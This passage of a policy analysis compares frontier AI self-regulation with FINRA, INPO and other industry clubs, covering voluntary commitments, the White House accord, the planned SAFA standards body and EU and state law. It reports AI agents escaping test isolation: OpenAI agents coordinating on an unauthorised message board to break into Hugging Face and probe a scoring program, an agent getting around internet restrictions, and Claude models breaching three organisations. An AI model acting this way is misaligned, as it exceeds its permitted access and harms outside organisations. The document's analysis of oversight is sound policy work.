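- Measurement: a public database, BrokerCheck, records customer disputes and disciplinary action against individual brokers, though it can't include misconduct that nobody noticed.
- Inspection: FINRA can demand documents and sworn testimony from its members.
- Penalty: it can fine and expel them. In June 2026 it expelled a New York firm over claims that its founders had traded excessively in customers' accounts to earn revenue, as Perera (2026), in *FINRA Expels NY Firm, Bars Founders Over Churning Scheme*, reports.
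- Regulator and coverage: the SEC stands behind it, and a firm cannot escape by resigning and carrying on as before.

The checklist would therefore predict a fairly effective club, but the record is less impressive. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, found that 7 percent of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, as did more than 15 percent at some of the largest firms. About a third of those with a record were repeat offenders. Half of the advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but other firms hired many of them. PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed* reports that 44 percent of those who lost their jobs were back in work within a year.

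These figures count advisers with any misconduct on record, not the number who break the rules each year, and a body that catches more offenders will record more misconduct. They therefore do not show that FINRA fails. FINRA covers nearly every broker, so researchers have no comparable group of outsiders. Measuring INPO's effect has the same problem.

But repeat offending does reveal a weakness. In a 2016 version of the paper, Egan and colleagues found that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. If 7 percent of advisers have a record, they would account for roughly 35 percent of new cases. Barring all of them would be a large improvement, but it would leave the roughly two-thirds of cases that involve advisers with clean records.

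The problem may persist because FINRA doesn't meet two conditions. Misconduct can be profitable, and brokerage firms are only weakly affected by each other's failures. Egan and colleagues found that misconduct was concentrated at firms with ordinary retail customers and in counties with low education, elderly populations and high incomes. They suggest that some firms "specialise" in misconduct and serve customers who don't check records, while others use a clean reputation to attract customers who do. A careful firm in that market can even gain from a rival's misconduct, whereas a careful nuclear operator would suffer from a rival's meltdown.

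This reading gives some support to the conditions on payoff and shared fate, which have little other evidence behind them. But it is an explanation after the fact. Someone who had filled in the checklist before seeing the data would probably have expected a better record, so a high score on most conditions does not guarantee a good record.

FINRA's own position may be getting weaker. In November 2024 a federal appeals court barred it from expelling a firm, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had a chance to review the decision, according to Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Enjoins FINRA from Expelling Member Before SEC Review* (2024). The judges reasoned that the Constitution requires a government body to supervise such a decision because federal law turns the loss of membership into "a flat legal prohibition on trading securities at all", as quoted by the law firm Katten. The court treated expulsion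 differently from other penalties because it closes the firm's business and a later review can't undo the damage, according to the law blog Notice & Comment.

The ruling was narrow, and FINRA can still expel members with the SEC's involvement. In October 2026, a broker also asked the Supreme Court to consider whether FINRA may impose fines through its own disciplinary process (Corso, 2026, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*).

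Members' complaints about FINRA's investigations have meanwhile gained sympathy. In June 2026, two outside experts commissioned by FINRA made 24 recommendations, according to National Law Review's *FINRA Considers Substantial Changes to Enforcement Program*. One would have FINRA consult a firm about the purpose and scope of a request for information before sending it. Another would stop FINRA from investigating some violations more than five years old. These changes could make investigations fairer and cheaper, but they could also give a dishonest firm more warning.

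FINRA's independence is also in doubt. After a 1996 enforcement action, the SEC required a majority of public representatives on the board of FINRA's predecessor. *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026), from a small news site, reports that FINRA has asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold the majority. If the SEC agrees, the firms FINRA polices would gain control of its board, and FINRA would keep its legal powers.

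## What frontier AI developers have promised and kept

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI models. Since 2023 they have made voluntary safety promises, mostly without inspectors or penalties. In 2026 some of their models broke into other organisations' computers during tests. Three developers then began planning a body to police the industry, and six companies signed a safety accord at the White House. By early December 2026 the body had apparently not launched, and the accord's signatories still had until the end of the year to hire outside auditors.

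| Date | Arrangement | Who takes part | What they promised | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | 7 companies, later 16 | Tests before release, security, openness about risks | Nobody officially |
| July 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | Founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | Joint research and shared good practice | Nobody |
| From September 2023 | Companies' own safety frameworks | 12 companies by the end of 2025 | Safeguards that tighten as models become more dangerous | Mainly the company itself |
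| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | 16 companies at first | To publish a framework and not to build models whose risks they cannot control | Nobody officially |
| September 12, 2026 | Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Permanent inside access for outside evaluators | The evaluators |
| September 2026 | Planned standards body | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Common rules on testing, incident reports and auditors | Undecided |
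| September 29, 2026 | White House accord | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | Internal controls, audits and a board committee | An auditor each company hires |

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

The White House commitments were eight legally non-binding promises. Companies said they would test models before release, partly with outside experts, for dangers such as help with hacking or biological weapons. They also said they would protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its safeguards.

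The Frontier Model Forum, founded the same month, was the closest thing the industry had to a club before 2026. It publishes research and good practices but does not inspect its members.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each framework was to explain what level of risk the company would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. A company that could not do this would not develop or release the model. By the end of 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Each company writes its own framework and can therefore rewrite it, a weakness that Potoski and Prakash see in any single-firm code.

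### How researchers graded the companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a detailed rubric to score all sixteen companies on the eight White House promises, based on what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent. Eleven scored zero on that promise, so the other five averaged about 54 percent.

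These scores measure disclosure. A company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would score zero, though it may have good reasons to keep its defences secret from thieves. But a company that promised openness about its safety work and then published nothing has not kept that promise, whatever it does in private. Without a comparison group, the scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything.

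The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation that called for a pause in AI development in 2023, publishes an AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or lower. No company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of systems more capable than people. The panel judged companies against its own view of good practice, so a low grade does not prove that a company broke a promise. The grades also predate the models, accidents and promises of 2026, so they are a poor guide to the companies' present conduct.

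### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first of the safety frameworks in September 2023, promising to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that promise when it rewrote the framework in February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In place of that promise, the company now publishes a safety roadmap and regular risk reports.

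Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace. The ten-firm example partly supports this, since a firm that is the only one to pay for safety ends up worse off. But Anthropic's rivals were also free to carry on in 2023, when it made the promise. The main change since then was that keeping the promise had come closer to hurting Anthropic's business.

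The new version is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed and which make no exception for a company whose competitors are close behind. No one enforces the commitments, so the conflict had no consequences for Anthropic.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks without step-by-step instructions. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts much of the world's openly available AI software.

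METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
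|---|---|
| July 11–13 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some of its training |
| August 26 | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish reports on the attack |
| September | A US senator opens an inquiry; the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirms a wider investigation of AI companies |
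| November | California sues OpenAI |

The public learned of the attack from its victim. OpenAI took another four days to establish that its own agents were probably responsible, which suggests that it was not watching them closely enough to notice a break-in that lasted three days. A full account came out 44 days after the attack ended, whereas INPO's reviews are never made public. OpenAI deserves some credit for letting outsiders examine what its agents had done.

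METR and Redwood could investigate because OpenAI cooperated, but they could not have compelled it to. Public authorities with that power became involved later. *Incumbent Advantage*, an AI Central blog post very critical of the leading developers, reports that the FTC planned to compel testimony from METR and from executives at OpenAI and Anthropic. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports that California's lawsuit cites the attack and alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing models without necessary safeguards. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

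When the accident happened, OpenAI was testing a model for hacking ability, as companies had promised in 2023 to do. Testing a model that is good at hacking is itself dangerous, and the promise did not cover how to contain the model.

Anthropic had the same problem. On July 30 it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). At least one breach therefore went undisclosed for about three months.

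In a separate case, OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health website, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the government called the incident unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review. These included considering compulsory reporting of such incidents within a fixed time and exploring legal protection for companies that report near misses, since companies may otherwise keep quiet about them.

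The White House has asked developers to report incidents. Its new Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials set up to oversee the most advanced AI, told companies in October that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, promising evaluators "permanent, employee-level access", according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,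 pledged the same within hours.

An evaluator with permanent access could see problems that a visitor would miss, including in models that a company uses internally and never releases. The Hugging Face agents were in a test, so examining only released products would not have caught them. The pledge's value depends on details such as who picks the evaluators, who pays them, and whether they may publish unfavorable findings without the company's consent. In early December it was unclear whether any evaluators had started work.

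Amodei has since asked for more than his own company promised. In a second essay, on November 30, he proposed a law requiring embedded evaluators at every leading developer, with rules modelled on bank supervision, according to Portfolio's Hungarian article *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026).

### The White House accord

On September 29 President Trump and six executives signed a one-page accord. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the four layers of control that each company is expected to have:

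- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that someone fixes the faults.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from both.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to write common standards, and accepted that governments might later turn the measures into law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign, although Microsoft had helped found the Frontier Model Forum.

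AI Central argues that the accord changes nothing, because every signatory already had all four layers and the text had no deadlines and no consequences for ignoring it. The claim that every signatory already had all four layers looks exaggerated. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies met officials on December 3 and agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31. Companies that already had both would not have needed three months to arrange them. The companies also agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, and said they would aim for a board committee to review compliance by the same date.

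These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, because by February an outsider should be able to ask each company who its auditor is. But the companies hire their own auditors, as Vale did before the Brumadinho dam collapsed. It is also unclear whether an auditor would test the models or, as with ISO 14001, only the company's procedures.

### The planned standards authority

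The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a joint standards body before Amodei's first essay. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that the three were working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) described a plan to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

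Most of what is known about SAFA comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, and other outlets have repeated their account. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* reports that SAFA would write rules for reporting safety incidents, set qualifications for auditors, and support outside organisations that test models before release. It would also define what developers' existing voluntary promises require in practice, which could settle arguments such as whether Anthropic's new framework honours the Seoul commitments.

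The working group had not agreed on whether SAFA should test models itself. A government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), already does some testing, but some members of the group think it lacks the resources to test thoroughly.

The companies planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) modelled it on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, but it would lack FINRA's legal backing. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that SAFA would have no government oversight and that its enforcement powers were still undefined in late September. Its funding and membership rules were also unsettled or undisclosed.

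The developers had wanted something stronger. In July, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a body backed by the US government. That month, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on one. White House officials drafted an executive order, but it stalled. An article on a Chinese financial news site, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), attributes this to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang. The White House then told the three developers to reach agreement within the industry first.

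Zuckerberg rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, arguing that each company should answer for its own products. 李 reports that SAFA would probably not assess Meta or many developers of open models (models that anyone can download and modify) in its first round, but could do so if their models became capable enough. SAFA would set that threshold, so three companies would decide when their competitors face new costs. Some people in the industry fear that this would shut competitors out. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, made a similar complaint about Amodei's proposals for legislation, saying that large developers can absorb the costs and small ones cannot.

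Another difficulty is that few people understand these models well enough to judge them, and many of those who do have worked with the companies. On the list of possible leaders, the candidates for chief executive included Sriram Krishnan, a former Trump adviser, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. The possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Christiano would advise on standards for a company whose foundation he helps govern. The companies had not yet approached everyone on the list, though.

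Someone involved in the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that founding another organisation might not solve the problem, because companies and politicians sometimes set one up to respond to public worry. The Forum had promised to work on common standards, and three years later its founders were still looking for a body that could enforce them.

### Slowing down without being told to

The companies have sometimes done more than they promised. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was offering its Mythos model only to selected partners, such as banks and large technology companies, though it had just added 150 organisations. Anthropic has since pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article. These delays came about nine months after Anthropic dropped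 its pledge to pause.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until August 28. About three weeks later, on September 20, an agent in another run got around its internet restrictions in a similar failure, and OpenAI paused training and other work involving tool use on its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic now cite such pauses when they call for regulation, according to Grande's *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (2026).

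Outsiders can't easily judge these delays, because developers also postpone models when they are short of computing power or the model isn't good enough, and only the company knows the original schedule. The delays were short, and each company chose when to end its own. Axios reported that many employees at both companies believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

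OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a promise that rivals could check more easily. Developers would agree on limits to model capability and not cross them until researchers could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One measure would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text (lower is better). A numerical limit is harder to dispute than a phrase like "adequate safeguards". But perplexity mostly reflects the first stage of training, and models gain many of their practical skills later, so a developer could stay within the limit and still build a much more dangerous system. Pachocki would combine it with other measurements, which the companies have yet to agree on.

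Amodei doubts that voluntary limits can hold, because a single company can break them. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote in November.

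## Scoring frontier AI on the checklist

Frontier AI developers partly meet five of the eight conditions and fail the other three (measurement, penalties and independence). No single AI club exists yet, so the grades cover all the industry's arrangements, and the laws behind them, as of early December 2026. Low confidence means better information could easily change the grade.

| Condition | Grade | Confidence | Main reason | What would raise the grade |
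|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Not met | High | No agreed figure shows whether a developer is getting safer | A common count of agents' escapes, with outside tests of how many each company catches |
| Inspection | Partly met | Medium | Skilled evaluators exist, but companies decide what they see | A guaranteed right to examine internal models and tests |
| Penalty | Not met | High | No industry body can punish a developer | A standards body that can publish failures and suspend members |
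| Regulator | Partly met | Medium | The EU can restrict a model, but no US agency has a clear power to do so | A US power to stop dangerous work, or a completed EU case |
| Shared fate | Partly met | Low | Politicians blame the whole industry, but investors have not deserted it | An insurance pool that makes developers pay for each other's accidents |
| Coverage | Partly met | Medium | Different companies have joined different arrangements | One code that includes Meta, xAI and leading Chinese developers |
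| Payoff | Partly met | Low | Preventing break-ins saves money, but delaying a model costs more | Liability to victims, or insurers that charge careless developers more |
| Independence | Not met | Medium | Companies write the rules and hire the auditors | Neutral funding and auditors the companies do not choose |

### What could stand in for reactor shutdowns

Outsiders can see reactor shutdowns and look up toxic releases. AI developers publish test results instead, and these are a poor guide to how a model will behave in use. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to learn much from a test about behaviour in other settings. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that models soon reach the top score on many tests, and that a certificate goes out of date if the company keeps changing its system.

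The nearest equivalent to an unplanned shutdown may be an escape, in which an AI agent gets into a computer system that its operators did not authorise it to enter. Developers could report escapes per million hours of agent work, but they can count only the escapes they notice. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in November that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing, and that her officials had learned of some incidents from the press. Developers must report serious incidents to the EU, but she said the EU still had no overall picture.

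Outsiders could correct for this by staging escapes and seeing how many a company catches. Suppose developers A and B run their agents for the same number of hours, and A reports 12 escapes while B reports 6. Testers then secretly stage 100 escapes at each company, and A catches 80 while B catches 30. If the staged escapes are as hard to spot as real ones, A had about 15 real escapes and B had about 20, so B had the worse record despite reporting fewer.

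Even a perfect count of escapes would cover only one hazard. A model could help someone design a biological weapon without escaping, so a developer that published only that count could repeat the mistake BP made with its injury rate.

### Who inspects, and who pays them

METR's reconstruction of the Hugging Face attack shows that capable inspectors exist. But according to the Council on Foreign Relations, companies grant evaluators access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on voluntary agreements for its pre-release testing of models.

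Evaluators also need staff who will talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak up. If he is right, the evaluators OpenAI has promised to admit will learn less than INPO's reviewers do, because nuclear staff know INPO will keep their criticism confidential.

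Most of the people who could inspect AI developers work for them. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. INPO solved a similar problem by borrowing employees from its members, but AI companies would be sending their staff to inspect a direct competitor.

Assessors' financial ties to AI companies are a further problem. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) warns that small assessors can come to depend on the companies they assess, and that individual assessors may own shares in a former employer or want a job at one of the companies. Its model for a solution is the German TÜV, which grew out of an association that entrepreneurs founded after a boiler exploded in 1865. But the Brazilian arm of TÜV SÜD, one of today's TÜV companies, certified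 the Brumadinho dam before it collapsed, which suggests that an inspector's good reputation gives little protection when the client chooses and pays the inspector.

The Council on Foreign Relations article recommends using only money from outside the industry to write safety specifications, while AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment. An AI club could combine this with Gujarat's system, in which auditors are paid from a central fund and assigned at random. The White House accord does neither, but OpenAI and Anthropic could still agree on better terms with their embedded evaluators, so confidence in the independence grade is only medium.

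### The law behind the promises

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task), restrict their sale and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A fine can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

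The Commission has begun to use these powers. On November 6 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their agents' escapes, and it received answers on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). It plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Officially it has only asked for information, and it has not fined anyone.

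The EU's AI Act exempts some research done before a product goes on sale, and the summer's breaches happened during tests, so the proceedings may depend on whether the exemption applies. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission could treat the breaches as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the companies successfully argue that they were exempt, the EU will have little power over accidents like these. The EU can also keep a model off the European market, but it cannot order a laboratory in California to stop training it.

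The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law on December 2 (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The main bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits and incident reports. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The Hugging Face attack would probably not have met that high threshold.

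As first written, the bill would have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits and incident reports. On November 19 one of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her party won both houses of Congress that month, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat backed the bill, overriding a veto by President Trump would take up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

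States have moved faster:

- California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026.
- New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar requirements.
- Illinois will require audits from 2028.

The California and New York laws rely on disclosure and fines, so neither gives the state a power like the NRC's to close a reactor. Illinois's audits are the closest equivalent to those the government imposed on offshore drillers, but they do not start for more than a year.

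The federal government has tried to weaken this backstop. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. In February the White House called a Utah bill on safety plans and incident reports "unfixable", and the bill then died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Existing negligence, product liability, consumer protection and criminal laws also cover AI companies, as Lina Khan points out in *Slippery slop*. California's lawsuit against OpenAI will help show how well such laws work, but courts usually act after the harm is done.

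### Penalties and profits

A developer that breaks its promises faces no penalty from its peers, and the planned standards body has not settled what penalties it could impose. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has asked the government to loosen antitrust restrictions so that companies can cooperate on safety. Unless a public authority backs the standards body, as the SEC backs FINRA, it may be able to do little more than embarrass its members.

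The EU's maximum fine, three percent of annual sales or about eleven days' revenue, gives a rough idea of the financial incentives. A six-week delay like Anthropic's would cost a company more than that if it lost more than about a quarter of its revenue for the period. A company could also expect to escape the fine some of the time, but losing access to the European market would cost far more.

A developer that contains its agents also avoids lawsuits and investigations. Two bills in Congress would strengthen this incentive by creating rights to sue over hacking by AI agents. INPO's members have a stronger incentive to be careful because a reactor that avoids emergencies sells more electricity. An AI developer, by contrast, can sell more, at least for a while, by releasing a model before it finishes testing.

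### Who is inside

OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents caused the best-known breaches, belong to all the main arrangements of 2026. Google and Meta signed the White House accord but had not signed the Paris call, a declaration that ten AI companies and six countries backed in November, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The Paris signatories agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong. The US and Chinese governments did not sign it, and it is unclear who would enforce the promises.

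This looks like fair coverage, but the two companies with the worst public records are also among those that have disclosed the most, and Virkkunen said other companies have had incidents too. A club also cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

### Whether one company's accident hurts the others

If AI companies share a reputation, an accident at one should make the others lose customers, investors or freedom to operate. No published figures seem to show customers leaving other developers after the Hugging Face attack. Investors have not pulled out either. In October, CNBC described capital flowing into the industry at historic levels, and Anthropic has since listed its shares in what Asianet Newsable called a blockbuster sale.

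The evidence is stronger for freedom to operate. Crowell & Moring reports that 56 percent of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and that voters passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres. These restrictions affect every developer, but voters may have been thinking about electricity bills and water rather than about escaped AI agents. In Britain, after an apparently AI-aided attack forced the work and pensions ministry offline, the prime minister warned that AI could start to cause significant harm, according to Mint's *How to stop doomscrolling about AI*.

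Regulators, however, can tell the companies apart. The Commission asked the largest developers general questions about testing but sent its detailed questions about escapes only to OpenAI and Anthropic. A careful rival might win business from those two. Now that Anthropic has public shareholders, researchers could use Barnett and King's method to test whether its share price falls after the next accident at OpenAI.

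### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

Akhil Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, argues that the largest AI companies increasingly understand that they are "hostages of one another". He thinks the nuclear industry offers them a blueprint for regulating themselves before they lose credibility or face legal consequences. He also argues that if one company pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel compelled to follow.

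A race creates different incentives from a shared reputation. A nuclear utility gained nothing when another ran its plant badly, so it had good reason to help INPO stop bad practice. An AI company that fears falling behind has reason to want a common limit, but also to break it once others obey. Bhardwaj is probably right that the companies depend on one another, but this alone won't make them police each other as utilities did. They would need inspections that can catch cheating.

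David Victor, a professor at UC San Diego who sits on INPO's advisory board, argued for peer review in the Los Angeles Times in September. He separates learning about risks, which INPO does, from imposing binding rules, which is the government's job. A few companies control most of the frontier market, so a small club could begin in the United States and expand. He accepts that companies will not want to lend key employees or expose trade secrets, but thinks enough engineers worry about AI to staff a well-paid inspectorate. His main concern is that companies regulate themselves partly out of fear of the government, but the US government seems to have lost the ability to intervene credibly, whoever is president.

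Since September, voters have elected a Congress more likely to legislate, California has sued OpenAI, and the EU is preparing its first cases. These events are the best evidence against Victor's pessimism, but none has yet forced a developer to stop anything, so his concern remains valid. His optimism about peer review is easier to challenge. He warns that reviewers who don't know what to look for can be worse than useless, and AI evaluators are still working out what to measure. Peach Bottom's managers also ignored INPO's advice for years, so learning and enforcement may be harder to separate than he suggests.

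Tom Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, wants AI companies to make decisions in the public interest. In an earlier essay, *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024), Wheeler and Levin proposed a supervised process for writing standards, continuing checks on compliance and a market that rewards companies for exceeding the standards. They argued that without enforceable standards for everyone, some companies would cut corners and leave society to bear the consequences. The record of Responsible Care and the voluntary offshore code supports this argument. OpenAI's Sam Altman also supports it, perhaps unintentionally. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026), he called for light regulation on the grounds that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits.

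The best reply to Wheeler is that an industry can usually have both a club and a regulator. INPO found problems that the NRC did not look for, and an AI club could start inspecting before Congress agrees on a law. That helps only if the club doesn't become a reason to postpone the law. Wheeler and Levin's supervised process leaves room for an industry body, so they may disagree with Victor mostly about whether public supervision must come first.

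Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, agrees that AI needs safety rules but calls the largest American developers a cartel for wanting to write them. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* he compares their plans with credit rating. In 1975 the SEC gave official status to three rating agencies without publishing how others could qualify, and 25 years later there were still only three. Companies paid the agencies to rate their securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to the risky mortgage investments behind the financial crisis. Gomez wants the public and governments to lead, in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*).

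Gomez could be right even though Cohere competes with the companies he criticises. But his example is mainly an argument against closed entry and raters that depend on their clients. A club could address both problems by publishing its entry criteria and stopping members from choosing their auditors. It could also apply its rules only to models above a certain capability, so that small developers don't face the same costs as large ones. Gomez's concern would remain if the three largest companies set that threshold, as the current plan for the standards body suggests they would. Cohere later signed the Paris call alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, so it does not object to every common standard.

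### The closest past club

Self-regulation in frontier AI most resembles offshore drilling's voluntary code before the Deepwater Horizon blowout. In both cases the American government let the industry write its own rules first. Both industries promised to manage risks through internal procedures, and outsiders had little reliable information about how well those procedures worked.

The scores support this comparison only weakly. AI's grades are closest to those of offshore drilling after 2010, when a federal rule made audits compulsory, and match on six of the eight conditions. They match those of the earlier voluntary offshore code and of Responsible Care since 2005 on five each. This result depends on the EU's powers. If only American law counted, AI's regulator grade would fall to "not met", and the voluntary offshore code would be the closest match, on six conditions.

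AI has far fewer leading companies than offshore drilling had, so one strict club could cover most of the frontier market. Some binding law already applies to AI, whereas the offshore code had none behind it for seventeen years. But AI changes much faster than drilling did, so a similar wait could be much more dangerous.
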